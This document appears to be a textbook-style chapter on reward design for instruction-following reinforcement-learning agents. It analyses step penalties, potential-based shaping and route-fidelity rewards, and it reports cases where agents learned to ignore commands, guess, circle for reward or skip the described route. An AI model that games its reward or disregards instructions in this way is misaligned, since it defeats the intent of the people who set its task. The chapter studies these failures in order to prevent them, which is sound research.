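The second condition is that the reward doesn't depend on the instruction, so R(s, a, c) = R(s, a) for every instruction c. If the instruction also contains no useful information about the state, the same actions are best under every instruction, and a blind policy can earn the maximum reward.

*Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Wang and Wu, 2022) studies such a case in MiniRTS, a simplified strategy game in which a player gathers resources, builds units and fights an enemy. A commander gives orders in ordinary language, such as "attack", "retreat" or "build an archer", and the agent controls the units. The agent earns reward only by winning. No program can check whether it has carried out an order, and many orders are poor ones. Pairs of humans won only 47.2% of the recorded games against a weak computer opponent.

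The researchers first trained a policy to imitate how people had carried out 63,285 commands. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning on the reward for winning, without giving it any commands. They compared this with their method, RED, which alternates the same reinforcement learning with more imitation of the human games and the agent's own wins. The table shows the share of games won under different commands at test time.

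| Commands | Imitation only | Imitation, then reward for winning | RED |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 57.5% | 57.8% |
| well chosen | 78.7% | 89.3% | 92.6% |
| random | 12.3% | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| deliberately bad | 0.2% | 15.9% | 0.9% |

An agent that obeys random commands should lose most of its games, and the imitation policy does when given such commands. After reinforcement learning, random commands hardly reduce the agent's win rate. This is only an approximate test of instruction use, but it suggests that the agent became much less obedient during reinforcement learning.

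The agent trained only to win still responded to commands. Well-chosen commands raised its win rate from 57.5% to 89.3%, and deliberately bad ones cut it to 15.9%. When told early in a game to build a particular unit, it did so between 82% and 99% of the time, depending on the unit. Xu and colleagues call the policy "command-ignorant", which seems too strong. They suggest that it kept some of what it had learned by imitation, and that an early order to build one unit is easier to follow than an order in the middle of a battle. Thirty students who played with the agents also noticed only a modest difference. When they ranked four agents by obedience, RED's average rank was 2.3 and the average rank of the agent trained only to win was 2.8.

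Because that agent received no commands during reinforcement learning, it may have lost some of its tendency to follow them. In a more informative experiment, the researchers gave random commands during RED's reinforcement learning phases, and the resulting policy won about as often with random commands as with none. It had learned to disregard the commands even though its training repeatedly returned to imitating people who followed them.

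A reward for winning could favour obedience if the commander were good enough. If half of the commanders chose well and half gave random orders, RED's figures imply that an agent that always obeyed would win about 61% of its games, against 58% for one that ignored every order. But an agent that could tell good orders from bad ones, and obeyed only the good ones, would win about 75%. Under this reward, commands are useful only as advice, so an agent can earn more by disobeying as it gets better at judging them.

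## Step penalties

Designers often subtract a small fixed amount from an agent's reward at every time step, called a *step penalty*, so that it finishes quickly. In the office building with the floor plan, for example, Liu and colleagues' agent lost 0.1 per step. A step penalty discourages waiting for time to run out, but it doesn't discourage all degenerate policies. It favours ending the episode by any means, including a wrong choice, and can make guessing earn more reward than following the instruction.

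### A bonus for ending the episode

Suppose that every step costs k and the episode ends after T steps. With discount factor γ, the penalties add up to

−k(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵀ⁻¹) = −k(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) = −k/(1 − γ) + γᵀ · k/(1 − γ)

The first term on the right, −k/(1 − γ), is the total discounted penalty the agent would receive if the episode never ended. It is the same for every policy, so it can't affect which policy is best. The second term is positive and is larger the sooner the episode ends. So a step penalty is equivalent, apart from a constant, to a bonus for ending the episode, however it ends.

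A penalty of k per step gives the agent the same incentives as a bonus of γk/(1 − γ) added to the reward on the last step, which is discounted by γᵀ⁻¹ in an episode of T steps. With γ = 0.99 and k = 0.01, the bonus is 0.99. If the right object gives +1 and the wrong one −1, training with the step penalty is then equivalent to training without it on rewards of +1.99 and −0.01. The right object is still worth 2 more than the wrong one, but the penalty for a wrong choice has almost disappeared. At k = 0.02, a wrong choice would be worth +0.98.

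The bonus is also the same under every instruction, so it adds nothing to the differences in reward from which an agent learns words.

Discounting also favors speed, but it does so by multiplying the final reward by a factor that shrinks with each step. A reward of zero stays zero, and a negative reward moves closer to zero the later it comes, so discounting alone gives an agent a reason to put off a wrong choice. The table shows the discounted return for episodes that end on step 15 or step 75, with γ = 0.99.

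| Final reward | Step 15, no step penalty | Step 75, no step penalty | Step 15, k = 0.01 | Step 75, k = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.73 | −0.05 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.14 | −0.53 |
| −1 | −0.87 | −0.48 | −1.01 | −1.00 |

With the step penalty, the agent no longer gains by delaying a wrong choice. A correct choice on step 75 now earns slightly less than zero, only a little more than the −0.14 that a guess on step 15 earns on average in a room with two objects.

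### The nearest exit

*Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, analyses a small world in which a high penalty for each step makes a bad ending the best choice. The world is a 4 × 3 grid with a wall in the middle. One corner is an exit worth +1, and the square below it is an exit worth −1. The agent starts in the opposite corner, five moves from the good exit and four from the bad one. Each move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and to one side or the other 20% of the time.

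With a penalty of 0.04 per step, the best policy avoids the squares near the bad exit, even when this means a detour. With a penalty of 0.2, it takes the shortest route to the good exit, despite the risk of slipping into the bad one. With a penalty above 1.6284, according to Russell and Norvig, the agent heads straight for the nearest exit, "even if the exit is worth –1".

Solving the equations for each square gives slightly different thresholds. Above a step penalty of about 1.56, an agent at the start heads for the bad exit. An agent on the square beside the bad exit turns towards the good one until the penalty exceeds about 1.65. The map for the harshest penalties in Gao's (2021) lecture notes on the same grid, *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, fits the range between these two values.

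The example can still apply to real tasks, even though its step cost of 1.6 is more than the good exit is worth. The cost has to be this high only because the agent gives up 2 points by taking the bad exit and saves a single move. If the bad exit saved 60 moves, a cost of about 2/60, or 0.033, would be enough to make it the better choice.

### Waiting for time to run out

With a limit of 300 steps, k = 0.01 and no discounting, an agent that selects nothing receives a total reward of −3. An agent that walks 15 steps to an object that is certain to be wrong receives −1.15, so even the worst possible choice is better than waiting.

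Discounting greatly narrows the gap between waiting and choosing the wrong object, because most of the step penalties for waiting come late. At γ = 0.99, waiting has a return of −0.95, and a choice that is certain to be wrong has a return of −1.01. An agent that guesses between two objects, with rewards of +1 and −1, is right half the time and averages −0.14, which is far better than waiting.

A step penalty could therefore help an agent that has learned to touch nothing. In the earlier room with one correct object and three wrong ones, a guess loses half a point on average. Without discounting, a step penalty of 0.5/285, or about 0.0018, is enough to make guessing in 15 steps better than waiting for 300. With γ = 0.99, the penalty needs to be about 0.0054. The agent then keeps collecting evidence about the words, but so far the penalty has only made it guess.

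A step penalty has to apply to standing still as well as to moving. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, built a grid world with two goals, which give rewards of 50 and 20. Each move incurs a penalty of 1, staying in place incurs none, and episodes last at most three steps. An agent that could tell how much time was left learned the best policy for this task, which is to go to the nearest goal if it can get there in time and otherwise stay where it is. In an instruction-following task, penalizing only movement would make abstaining more attractive, since an agent that guesses has to walk to an object first.

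A designer could instead apply a single penalty when time runs out, which discourages waiting without rewarding a quick finish. However, discounting weakens a late penalty. In the four-object room with γ = 0.99 and a limit of 300 steps, the penalty would have to be about 9 to make guessing better than waiting. With a limit of 100 steps, about 1.2 would be enough.

### When guessing becomes the best policy

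Without a step penalty or discounting, an agent earns more by following the instruction than by guessing whenever following is more accurate. If there is a step penalty, which one earns more also depends on how many steps each takes.

Let the follower take D steps on average and choose correctly with probability q, and let the guesser take d steps to select one of N objects. A right choice gives +1, a wrong one −p, and each step costs k. Leaving discounting aside, the averages are

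V(follow) = (1 + p)q − p − kD

V(guess) = (1 + p)/N − p − kd

Following earns more as long as (1 + p)(q − 1/N) is larger than k(D − d). If following takes longer, the two are equal at

k* = (q − 1/N)(1 + p)/(D − d)

For two objects, a wrong-choice penalty of 1, an accuracy of 95% and 60 extra steps, k* is 0.45 × 2/60 = 0.015. Above that value, guessing is the better policy. Discounting by 0.99 lowers the threshold to about 0.011. At a step penalty of 0.01, following is then only slightly better than guessing, even though the penalty looks harmless beside a reward of 1.

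| Extra steps needed to follow | k* with two objects, p = 1, q = 0.95 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.045 |
| 60 | 0.015 |
| 150 | 0.006 |

The realistic number of extra steps depends on the layout. Hermann and colleagues started their agent equally far from both objects, so following the instruction would have taken little longer than guessing, and a fairly large step penalty would probably have been safe. In the word-learning study by Hill and colleagues, the agent typically needed around 60 actions for a whole task in one small room. A difference of 60 steps is more plausible in a building with several rooms, where a guesser takes the first object it meets while a follower has to keep looking. Neither team describes using a step penalty.

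The threshold is lower still while the agent is learning. Rearranging the formula gives the accuracy at which following starts to pay:

q = 1/N + k(D − d)/(1 + p)

With k = 0.01 and the other numbers as before, this threshold is 80%. An agent that has learned enough words to be right 70% of the time then earns less by using them than by grabbing the nearest object, so training pushes it back towards guessing. Without the step penalty, using the words would earn more than guessing at any accuracy above 50%. The best available policy can therefore be hard to learn, because half-learned versions of it earn less than guessing.

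An agent may also choose the wrong object even when it understands the instruction perfectly. Suppose the named object is 120 steps farther away than the other one. At k = 0.02, the extra steps reduce the agent's reward by 2.4, but choosing correctly adds only 2, so the agent will take the wrong object. Removing the instruction at test time would reveal some of this behavior, but better language learning wouldn't change it.

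There is a simple way to choose a safe value. The difference D − d can't be larger than the time limit, so following beats guessing at any walking distance if k is below (q − 1/N)(1 + p) divided by the limit. For two objects and 300 steps, that is 0.9/300, or 0.003. In the four-object room, the same rule gives 0.0047, while guessing beats waiting above 0.0018. A step penalty between those two values would put the three policies in the right order, with following first, guessing second and abstaining last. (Discounting shifts both limits, and with a discount factor of 0.99 a very slow follower can lose to a guesser even without a step penalty.)

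A designer who wants a higher step penalty can also raise the wrong-choice penalty, p. At k = 0.03 and 60 extra steps, following two objects' names with 95% accuracy earns more than guessing only if p is above 3. An agent that can't read yet would lose heavily by guessing, but it would lose even more by waiting, so it would keep trying.

BabyAI's formula reduces the reward for time taken only when the agent succeeds, so ending an episode quickly with a wrong choice earns nothing. An agent that guesses still benefits from saving time, but only when its guess is right.

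### Searching, and scenes that reveal the task

As in the example of the four doors and the sign, a step penalty discourages searching only where reading saves time.

A step penalty can't make an agent read the instruction if the scene already reveals the task. In a kitchen where the only instruction is to close the drawer, a robot that always closes it takes as many steps as one that reads the instruction first. The general formula for k* replaces 1/N with the ceiling C, the highest success rate possible from the scene alone. If C is 1, q − C can't be positive, so no step penalty makes reading worthwhile. If reading also takes time, then a step penalty makes ignoring the instruction strictly better.

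A step penalty also doesn't help when the reward checks too little. In the earlier example, where the program accepts any cup on the tray, the agent needs 20 steps to take the nearer cup and an average of 30 to follow the instruction. A penalty of 0.01 per step adds another 0.1, before discounting, to the advantage of ignoring the colour.

| Degenerate policy | Effect of a step penalty |
|---|---|
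| abstaining | discourages it, if standing still costs as much as moving |
| guessing | encourages it if following takes longer, and makes it the better policy above k* |
| searching | discourages it only if reading saves time |
| doing what the scene suggests | none, or a slight push towards it |
| satisfying a reward that checks too little | encourages it if the shortcut is faster |

### Rewards with the wrong sign

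A reward for every step, by contrast, makes the agent avoid ending the episode. In Russell and Norvig's grid world, an agent rewarded on every square that isn't an exit gets the most reward by avoiding both exits forever.

Researchers have found both effects in *adversarial imitation learning*, where nobody writes the reward by hand. A network called the discriminator learns to distinguish an expert's actions from the agent's, and gives each action a score D between 0 and 1 for how expert-like it is. The agent's reward is a function of that score. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that common choices of this function have a fixed sign. Whatever the discriminator has learned, −log(1 − D) is never negative, which rewards the agent for prolonging the episode, and log D is never positive, which gives the agent an incentive to end it.

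Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal, but an agent could go back from the second state to the first once before finishing. They calculate rewards of about 0.3 for the expert's first move, 0.477 for its second, and zero for the move back. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the expert's route returns 0.77 and the route with the loop returns 1.06, so the agent earns more by repeating the first move before going to the goal.

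In a further experiment, Kostrikov and colleagues isolated the effect of the reward's sign by fixing the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every action. The agent therefore received the same positive reward on every step and no information about the expert. They used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episodes end early if it falls over. The constant reward was enough to teach the agent to stay upright. It reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than an agent trained to copy the demonstrations directly. Pardo and colleagues observed an unwanted effect of rewarding survival in the same environment. In some of their runs without discounting, the robot stood still and collected its bonus for staying alive instead of hopping forward.

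Negative rewards produced the same behaviour as a harsh step penalty would. A third reward function, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the untrained agent's actions, so most rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents then commonly learn to end the episode early to avoid further penalties, without trying to imitate the expert.

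They trace these biases to what happens after the end. Reinforcement learning treats a finished episode as if the agent had entered an *absorbing state*, which it never leaves and where every further reward is zero. Zero is attractive if ordinary steps cost something, and unattractive if they pay. Their remedy is to learn a reward r_abs for the absorbing state too, which changes the return at the last step from the final reward r_T to

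r_T + γ · r_abs/(1 − γ)

The second part has the same form as the bonus derived above. A step penalty affects how policies compare only because it stops when the episode ends. If the absorbing state also carried a penalty of k per step, r_abs would be −k, the two would cancel, and every policy would incur the same total discounted penalty, k/(1 − γ), however long its episodes lasted.

Their closest task to instruction following requires a robot arm to reach whichever of three blocks an input specifies, as quickly as possible. The agent trained with −log(1 − D) and no reward for the absorbing state failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations, while the corrected method learned the task quickly. This confirms that the sign of the reward can make an agent fail at a task with a specified target. But the failing agent had an incentive to avoid finishing, so the result isn't evidence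 about guessing. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes a practical drawback of the correction, which is that the developer has to add the extra states to the environment.

### Time limits

A time limit cuts off slow policies without rewarding fast ones. It can stop an agent from trying every door, but a wrong choice on step 15 earns no more than one on step 250. It also doesn't discourage abstaining, since an agent that waits still gets a reward of 0.

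The combined effect of a time limit and a step penalty depends on how the learning algorithm treats the moment when time runs out. Pardo and colleagues distinguish tasks that end at the limit from tasks in which the limit only serves to restart training. In the second case, they recommend *bootstrapping*, which means adding the agent's estimate of the return it would have collected by continuing. Without bootstrapping, the algorithm learns as if the step penalties stopped at the limit.

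How the algorithm treats the time limit makes a large difference when the limit is short. Suppose there are five objects, a wrong choice costs 1, each step costs 0.01 and time runs out after 30 steps, with γ = 0.99. A guess on step 15 returns −0.66 on average. Waiting returns −0.26 if the limit counts as a real ending, and −1 if the algorithm bootstraps as if the waiting continued. The same step penalty therefore favours waiting in the first case and guessing in the second.

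An agent that can tell how much time remains may also behave differently towards the end of an episode. Russell and Norvig describe a square where the short route to the good exit leads past the bad one. With 100 steps left, the agent has time to take the safe, longer route, but with three steps left it has to risk the short one. Pardo and colleagues trained a Hopper robot that received the remaining time as an input, and it learned to throw itself forward just before the limit, when falling no longer reduced its total reward. An instruction-following agent could similarly look for the named object while there is time and grab the nearest object when there isn't. Even without a step penalty, this would increase its expected reward whenever a guess earns more on average than running out of time.

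### A missing experiment

None of the studies described so far trained agents to follow instructions while varying only the step penalty. The thresholds above come from derivations, and the evidence that agents respond to such incentives comes from grid worlds and imitation tasks.

This would be easy to test directly. Researchers could train copies of one agent with step penalties of 0, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 in a two-object room where following the instruction takes about 60 steps longer than taking the nearest object. They would need to record how often the agent selects anything, how often it is right and how long it takes, because average reward combines all three. At 0.03, the calculation predicts that the agent will select quickly and be right about half the time. The result at 0.01 would be more interesting, because following the instruction is still slightly better than guessing for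 an agent that already reads instructions well, but worse for one that is only beginning to read them.

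## Reward shaping and rewards for the route

A step penalty can change which policy earns the most reward. *Reward shaping* also adds to the task reward, usually to speed up learning. For example, an agent that has to pick a chair might earn a little extra for every step towards it, so that it gets useful feedback long before it touches anything. Designers want shaping to leave the best policy unchanged, and Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that guarantees this.

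### The theorem and its proof

The designer assigns a number, the *potential*, to every state. The potential can also depend on the instruction, which stays the same throughout an episode and so can count as part of the state. Written Φ(s, c), it might be higher the closer the agent is to the named object. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the task reward plus

F = γΦ(s′, c) − Φ(s, c)

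This is *potential-based shaping*. If Φ is zero in every state where an episode stops, the shaped reward has the same best policies as the task reward alone.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives the proof for tasks that end. In an episode of three steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁, c) − Φ(s₀, c)] + γ[γΦ(s₂, c) − Φ(s₁, c)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃, c) − Φ(s₂, c)] = γ³Φ(s₃, c) − Φ(s₀, c)

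Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, discounted by the same amount, so it cancels. An episode of N steps therefore leaves γᴺΦ(s_N, c) − Φ(s₀, c). The potential at the end is zero, so only −Φ(s₀, c) remains. This term depends on the starting position and the instruction, neither of which the agent chooses. Shaping therefore shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount and doesn't change how the policies rank.

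The proof doesn't depend on what the agent can see, so a designer can compute the potential from the exact distance to the chair even if the agent receives only images. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of extra reward can change the best policy in some environment.

### What safe shaping does to a guesser

In an invented example, an agent starts 10 steps from a chair and 10 steps from a refrigerator, and the instruction is "pick the chair". The agent gets +1 for touching the chair and −1 for touching the refrigerator. The potential is −0.05 times the number of steps between the agent and the chair, and zero once the episode ends. Just before the agent touches the refrigerator, it is 8 steps from the chair. The table leaves out discounting.

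| The agent | Shaping on the way | Shaping on the last step | Task reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| picks the chair | +0.45 | +0.05 | +1 | 1.5 |
| picks the refrigerator | +0.10 | +0.40 | −1 | −0.5 |
| stands still until time runs out | 0 | +0.50 | 0 | 0.5 |

The last step keeps the shaping neutral, even though it gives the most to the agent that has made the least progress. Each agent collects 0.5 in total, so guessing earns the same on average as standing still, just as it did without shaping.

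A degenerate policy is therefore optimal under potential-based shaping exactly when it is optimal under the task reward alone. In the earlier two-cup example, where the program accepts either cup, taking the nearer one returned about 0.08 more than following the instruction. A potential based on the distance to the red cup wouldn't change that difference, however large the shaping rewards were.

Reward shaping can help an agent whose learning is stuck at a poor policy. Normally, an agent that guesses finds out whether it was right only when it touches something. With the potential above, the agent earns reward for walking towards whichever object the instruction calls for, the chair or the refrigerator, so it gets feedback about the words at nearly every step.

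Many algorithms learn Q-values, estimates of the return from taking a given action in a given state. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a learner whose initial Q-values come from the potential makes the same updates as one that starts without them and receives the shaping rewards. Potential-based shaping therefore resembles a good first guess about which states are valuable. It affects where learning starts and how quickly it proceeds, but the task reward still determines which policy is best.

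Shaping can teach an agent about language only if the potential Φ depends on the instruction. If Φ measured the distance to the nearest object of any kind, the theorem would still hold, and the shaping might encourage an agent that touches nothing to approach objects. But the feedback would be the same under every instruction, so the agent would learn nothing about language from it. A program can compute the distance to the *named* object only if it can already identify which object the instruction refers to.

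### Potential left over at the end

If the potential isn't zero where the episode stops, the return keeps the term γᴺΦ(s_N, c), which depends on where and when the agent finishes. Grześ gives an example with two possible endings. One has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. From a state with zero potential, the shaped reward for the last step is 100 + 10γ for the first ending and 1,000γ for the second. The agent therefore prefers the ending with no task reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

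A much smaller error can encourage guessing. In the two-object task with rewards of +1 and −1, suppose that the potential is 0 at the starting position and rises to 0.3 at either object, and that the designer forgets to reset it at the end. Without discounting, the right object is then worth +1.3 and the wrong one −0.7. A guess averages 0.3, while an agent that stays where it started gets 0, so guessing is now better than abstaining. Following the instruction still earns the most, at 1.3. But the leftover 0.3 has the same effect as the ending bonus hidden in a step penalty, because the agent gets it for touching either object. With discounting, it also encourages the agent to choose sooner. At γ = 0.99, it adds 0.26 to a choice on step 15 and 0.14 to a choice on step 75.

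The condition also applies when an episode ends at a time limit. In the room with one correct object and three wrong ones, if the potential beside an object is 0.29 and the designer doesn't reset it when time runs out, an agent that walks up to an object and waits gets 0.29. The same leftover potential raises the average reward for a guess from −0.5 to only −0.2, so waiting would be the best available policy for an agent that can't read.

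If the time limit only restarts training and the algorithm bootstraps, however, the potential should keep its ordinary value at the time limit. Under shaped rewards, the algorithm's estimate of the return from continuing already contains −Φ(s_N, c), which cancels the leftover.

Setting the last shaping *reward* to zero, instead of the final state's potential, doesn't solve the problem. Grześ proposed this in earlier work but rejects it in the 2017 paper. The earlier shaping rewards still add up to a discounted potential for the state just before the end, and that state also depends on what the agent did. The mistake is easy to make when the potential is highest beside the object, because the correct last shaping reward is then negative and looks like a punishment for arriving.

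### Paying an agent to go in circles

Designers also use extra rewards that don't come from a potential. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded progress towards the goal, and the agent learned to ride in a loop and collect that reward repeatedly. Grześ explains that if an area gives a positive reward and there is no penalty for leaving, the agent gains by returning to it. Potential-based shaping prevents this. Without discounting, the changes in potential around any loop add up to zero, because the agent ends up at the potential it started from.

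Penalizing an agent for moving away from its destination isn't always enough to prevent detours. In *VLN BERT*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2020) trained an agent on Room-to-Room (R2R), a dataset of written route descriptions for scanned buildings. The agent moves between fixed viewpoints and should stop within 3 metres of the destination. It received +1 for each move that brought it closer and −1 for any other move, plus +2 for stopping within that distance or −2 for stopping elsewhere. *VLN BERT* warns that an agent could learn to take a longer or even a cyclic path to collect more of this reward.

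A simple calculation confirms that such a loop exists. Suppose a corridor has three viewpoints, 6, 8 and 10 metres from the destination, and the agent can move directly between any two of them. It starts at 6 metres, moves back to 10 in one step, and returns in two steps, stopping at 8 on the way.

| Hop | Fixed reward by direction | Change in distance |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m to 10 m | −1 | −4 |
| 10 m to 8 m | +1 | +2 |
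| 8 m to 6 m | +1 | +2 |
| total | +1 | 0 |

The agent gains 1 point per loop under the fixed reward and nothing under a reward equal to the change in distance. The fixed reward counts hops regardless of their length, so no potential function can reproduce it.

With enough discounting, the loop lowers the agent's return because it delays the rewards for finishing. Suppose the agent is at 6 metres and needs three more hops before it stops. At γ = 0.99, taking those hops directly returns 4.91, while making one loop first returns 5.73. At γ = 0.9, the direct route returns 4.17 and the loop 3.75. The loop gives the higher return only when γ is above roughly 0.935.

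Hong and colleagues don't report an agent that went in circles. They trained theirs with a mixture of reinforcement learning and imitation of the correct routes, which probably discouraged circling.

### Moving blocks for immediate reward

*Mapping Instructions and Visual Observations to Actions with Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Langford and Artzi, 2017) uses shaping for a task that involves both language and planning. The agent sees, from above, a board of up to 20 blocks marked with logos or digits. An instruction might be to move the Toyota block to the right of the SRI block. At each step the agent moves one block in one of four directions or stops, which makes 81 possible actions, and a task takes 15.4 steps on average. The agent gets +1 for stopping with the block in the right place, −1 for stopping with it anywhere else or trying an impossible move, and −0.02 for every other action.

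An untrained agent would almost never reach the +1 by chance, so Misra and colleagues added two shaping terms. One uses a potential that rises as the blocks get closer to their goal positions. The other favours the action taken in a demonstration when the agent is near a demonstrated position. This second term helps when another block is in the way and the agent has to move away from the goal for a while.

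The table shows how far the blocks ended up from their goal positions on average, in block widths, on the development data. Each figure is the best of three runs.

| Agent | Mean error |
|---|---|
| immediate reward with both shaping terms | 3.60 |
| the same without the demonstration term | 3.74 |
| the same without the distance term | 4.33 |
| imitation only | 4.65 |
| total reward with both shaping terms | 5.57 |
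| stops at once | 5.95 |
| negative distance to the goal in place of the task reward | 8.36 |

The distance term helped more than the demonstration term, possibly because the agent had learned from the demonstrations by imitation before reinforcement learning began. In the last row, the agent received the negative distance instead of the change in distance. Learning did not converge, and the agent did worse than one that never moved a block.

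The best agent seems to have used the words in its instructions. Its mean error was 3.49 on instructions containing only words from training, 3.97 with one unknown word and 4.19 with two. Harder instructions may also contain more rare words, so this is weaker evidence than a test with swapped instructions would be.

The theorem does not cover this agent, as Misra and colleagues acknowledge, because they trained it to maximise the immediate reward of each action and the proof applies to the sum of rewards over a whole episode. When the algorithm ignores later rewards, nothing cancels the extra reward for a step towards the goal. Almost every legal move receives the same penalty of 0.02 under the task reward, so the shaping terms determine which move is best. Misra and colleagues leave open whether the shaping changes the ranking of policies. Any change probably did little harm in this task,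 since both shaping terms depend on the goal and therefore on the instruction.

Training on the total reward would not have met the conditions either, at least with the distance term as defined. That potential isn't zero where the agent stops, so the sum includes a leftover reward for finishing closer to the goal.

The agent also had trouble stopping. It took 28.7 steps on average, almost twice as many as the demonstrations, and reached the 40-step limit in 55.2% of tasks. Misra and colleagues attribute this to how rarely the agent reaches a finished state during training. Training on immediate rewards may have made it worse, because it leaves out the penalties for later moves. If the agent has a 40% chance of being in the right place, stopping has an expected reward of −0.2, while another move has a reward of −0.02 before shaping.

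### Rewards that check only the destination

A route description such as "go through the kitchen and stop by the piano" asks for more than arriving at the piano, but a common reward for navigation agents checks only where the agent ends up. Ilharco, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping*, trained one agent in this way. Each hop earned the reduction in distance to the destination, and stopping earned +1 within 3 metres of it and −1 elsewhere. The distances cancel just as potentials do, so without discounting the total is

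(distance at the start) − (distance at the end) ± 1

The reward is the same for every route between the same two points, so an agent told to go through the kitchen loses nothing by skipping it. With discounting, the agent earns more if skipping the kitchen makes its route shorter.

This problem can go unnoticed in R2R because the described routes lead directly to the destination. An agent that works out where to stop and takes the shortest way there will usually follow the description too. Jain and colleagues created Room-for-Room (R4R) to distinguish following the instructions from reaching the destination. They joined pairs of R2R routes, along with their instructions, into longer and more winding routes, some of which lead back to the starting point.

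Suppose an instruction tells the agent to walk 8 metres to the end of a corridor and come back, with a viewpoint every 4 metres. An agent that stops at once is already at the destination and receives 1. An agent that walks the whole route loses 8 on the way out and regains 8 on the way back, so it also receives a total of 1 before discounting. At γ = 0.99 its return falls to 0.80, which makes stopping at once the better policy. The agent that stops at once is degenerate but not necessarily instruction-blind, since it may have read the instruction to find out that the route ends where it began.

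In buildings not used for training, an agent that moved at random succeeded, by ending up near the destination, on 13.7% of R4R routes and 5.1% of R2R routes. The R4R rate is probably higher because some R4R routes end near their start.

### Measuring whether the agent took the route

Jain and colleagues proposed a measure, *Coverage weighted by Length Score* (CLS), that averages how close the agent's path came to each point on the described route. It then multiplies this coverage by a score that falls if the agent's path is longer or shorter than that coverage would require. CLS ignores order, so an agent told to walk clockwise around a table and return to the door gets full marks if it walks anticlockwise instead.

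Ilharco and colleagues wanted a measure that takes order into account, and adapted *dynamic time warping* (DTW), a method long used in speech processing. It pairs the points of the described route R with the points of the agent's path Q. Every point needs at least one partner, the pairs must keep both sequences in order, and the two starting points and the two end points must be paired. DTW(R, Q) is the smallest total distance between partners that any such pairing can achieve. The normalised version is

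nDTW(R, Q) = exp(−DTW(R, Q) / (|R| · d))

Here |R| is the number of points on the described route and d is the distance threshold for success, 3 metres in these buildings. A perfect match scores 1, and the score approaches 0 as the paths move apart.

In the corridor, the described route has five points, at 0, 4, 8, 4 and 0 metres from the start. An agent that stands still has only one point, at 0, which must be paired with all five. The distances add up to 16, so its nDTW is exp(−16/15), or 0.34. An agent that turns round after 4 metres scores exp(−4/15), or 0.77.

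To check that nDTW matches what people want, Ilharco and colleagues showed nine raters sets of paths, each with a reference path and five alternatives, and asked which alternative they would prefer from a robot told to take the reference path. Ranking the alternatives by nDTW matched the raters' preferences more closely than ranking them by CLS in 162 sets and less closely in 46. The paths were random routes on an artificial grid, so the raters were comparing shapes on a map, not judging whether a robot had followed a worded instruction.

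### Rewarding the route

A *fidelity reward* is a reward for matching the described route. Ilharco and colleagues trained a second agent that received the change in nDTW after every hop. The agent also received up to 1 for stopping near the destination, with more for stopping closer and nothing for a failure. The table shows the hop-by-hop rewards in the corridor for an agent that follows the instruction.

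| Position after the hop | Change-in-distance reward | nDTW of the path so far | Change-in-nDTW reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | 0.34 | – |
| 4 m out | −4 | 0.59 | +0.24 |
| 8 m out | −4 | 0.45 | −0.14 |
| back at 4 m | +4 | 0.77 | +0.32 |
| back at the start | +4 | 1.00 | +0.23 |
| total | 0 | | +0.66 |

The second hop is correct but earns a negative reward, because nDTW compares the unfinished path with the whole route and the agent is now far from the route's end. Later hops make up for this loss. When the rewards are added up, the intermediate nDTW values cancel, leaving the nDTW of the finished path minus the nDTW at the start. With the reward for stopping at the destination included, the obedient agent gets 1.66, an agent that turns round halfway gets 1.42, and an agent that stands still gets 1.

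This sum explains why the fidelity reward can correct the agent's behaviour. The reward has the form of a change in potential, where the potential is the nDTW of the path so far, but that potential isn't zero at the end. In the two-object task, a leftover potential caused trouble because the agent got it for touching any object. Here the leftover is larger when the path matches the instruction more closely, so it changes the objective in the direction the designer wants. Resetting the potential to zero at the end would satisfy the theorem, but standing still would again earn as much as walking the route.

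Ilharco and colleagues tested both agents in buildings not used for training. All figures are percentages. SPL is the success rate, reduced when successful paths are longer than the shortest one, and SDTW is nDTW with failures counted as zero.

| Measure | R2R, random | R2R, goal reward | R2R, fidelity reward | R4R, random | R4R, goal reward | R4R, fidelity reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| success | 5.1 | 43.7 | 44.4 | 13.7 | 28.7 | 28.5 |
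| SPL | 3.3 | 38.4 | 41.4 | 2.2 | 15.0 | 21.4 |
| CLS | 29.0 | 53.5 | 57.5 | 22.3 | 33.4 | 35.4 |
| nDTW | 27.9 | 54.4 | 58.3 | 18.5 | 26.9 | 30.4 |
| SDTW | 3.6 | 36.1 | 38.3 | 4.1 | 11.4 | 12.6 |

On R4R the two agents reached the destination equally often, but the one with the fidelity reward stayed closer to the route, which the success rate alone would not have shown. The improvement was modest, with an nDTW of 30.4% compared with 26.9% for the other agent. Random movement scores 18.5%, so most of the difficulty of following these routes remained. The agents' rewards for stopping also differed, so rewarding changes in nDTW may not explain the whole improvement.

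Hong and colleagues combined both approaches. They kept the fixed rewards of +1 and −1 for direction and added a reward equal to the change in nDTW, a bonus of twice the final nDTW for a successful stop, and a penalty for reaching the target and then leaving it. In one version of their agent, the combined reward shortened the average path in unfamiliar buildings from 12.62 to 11.86 metres and raised the success rate from 58.3% to 58.7%. They describe the gain as slight.

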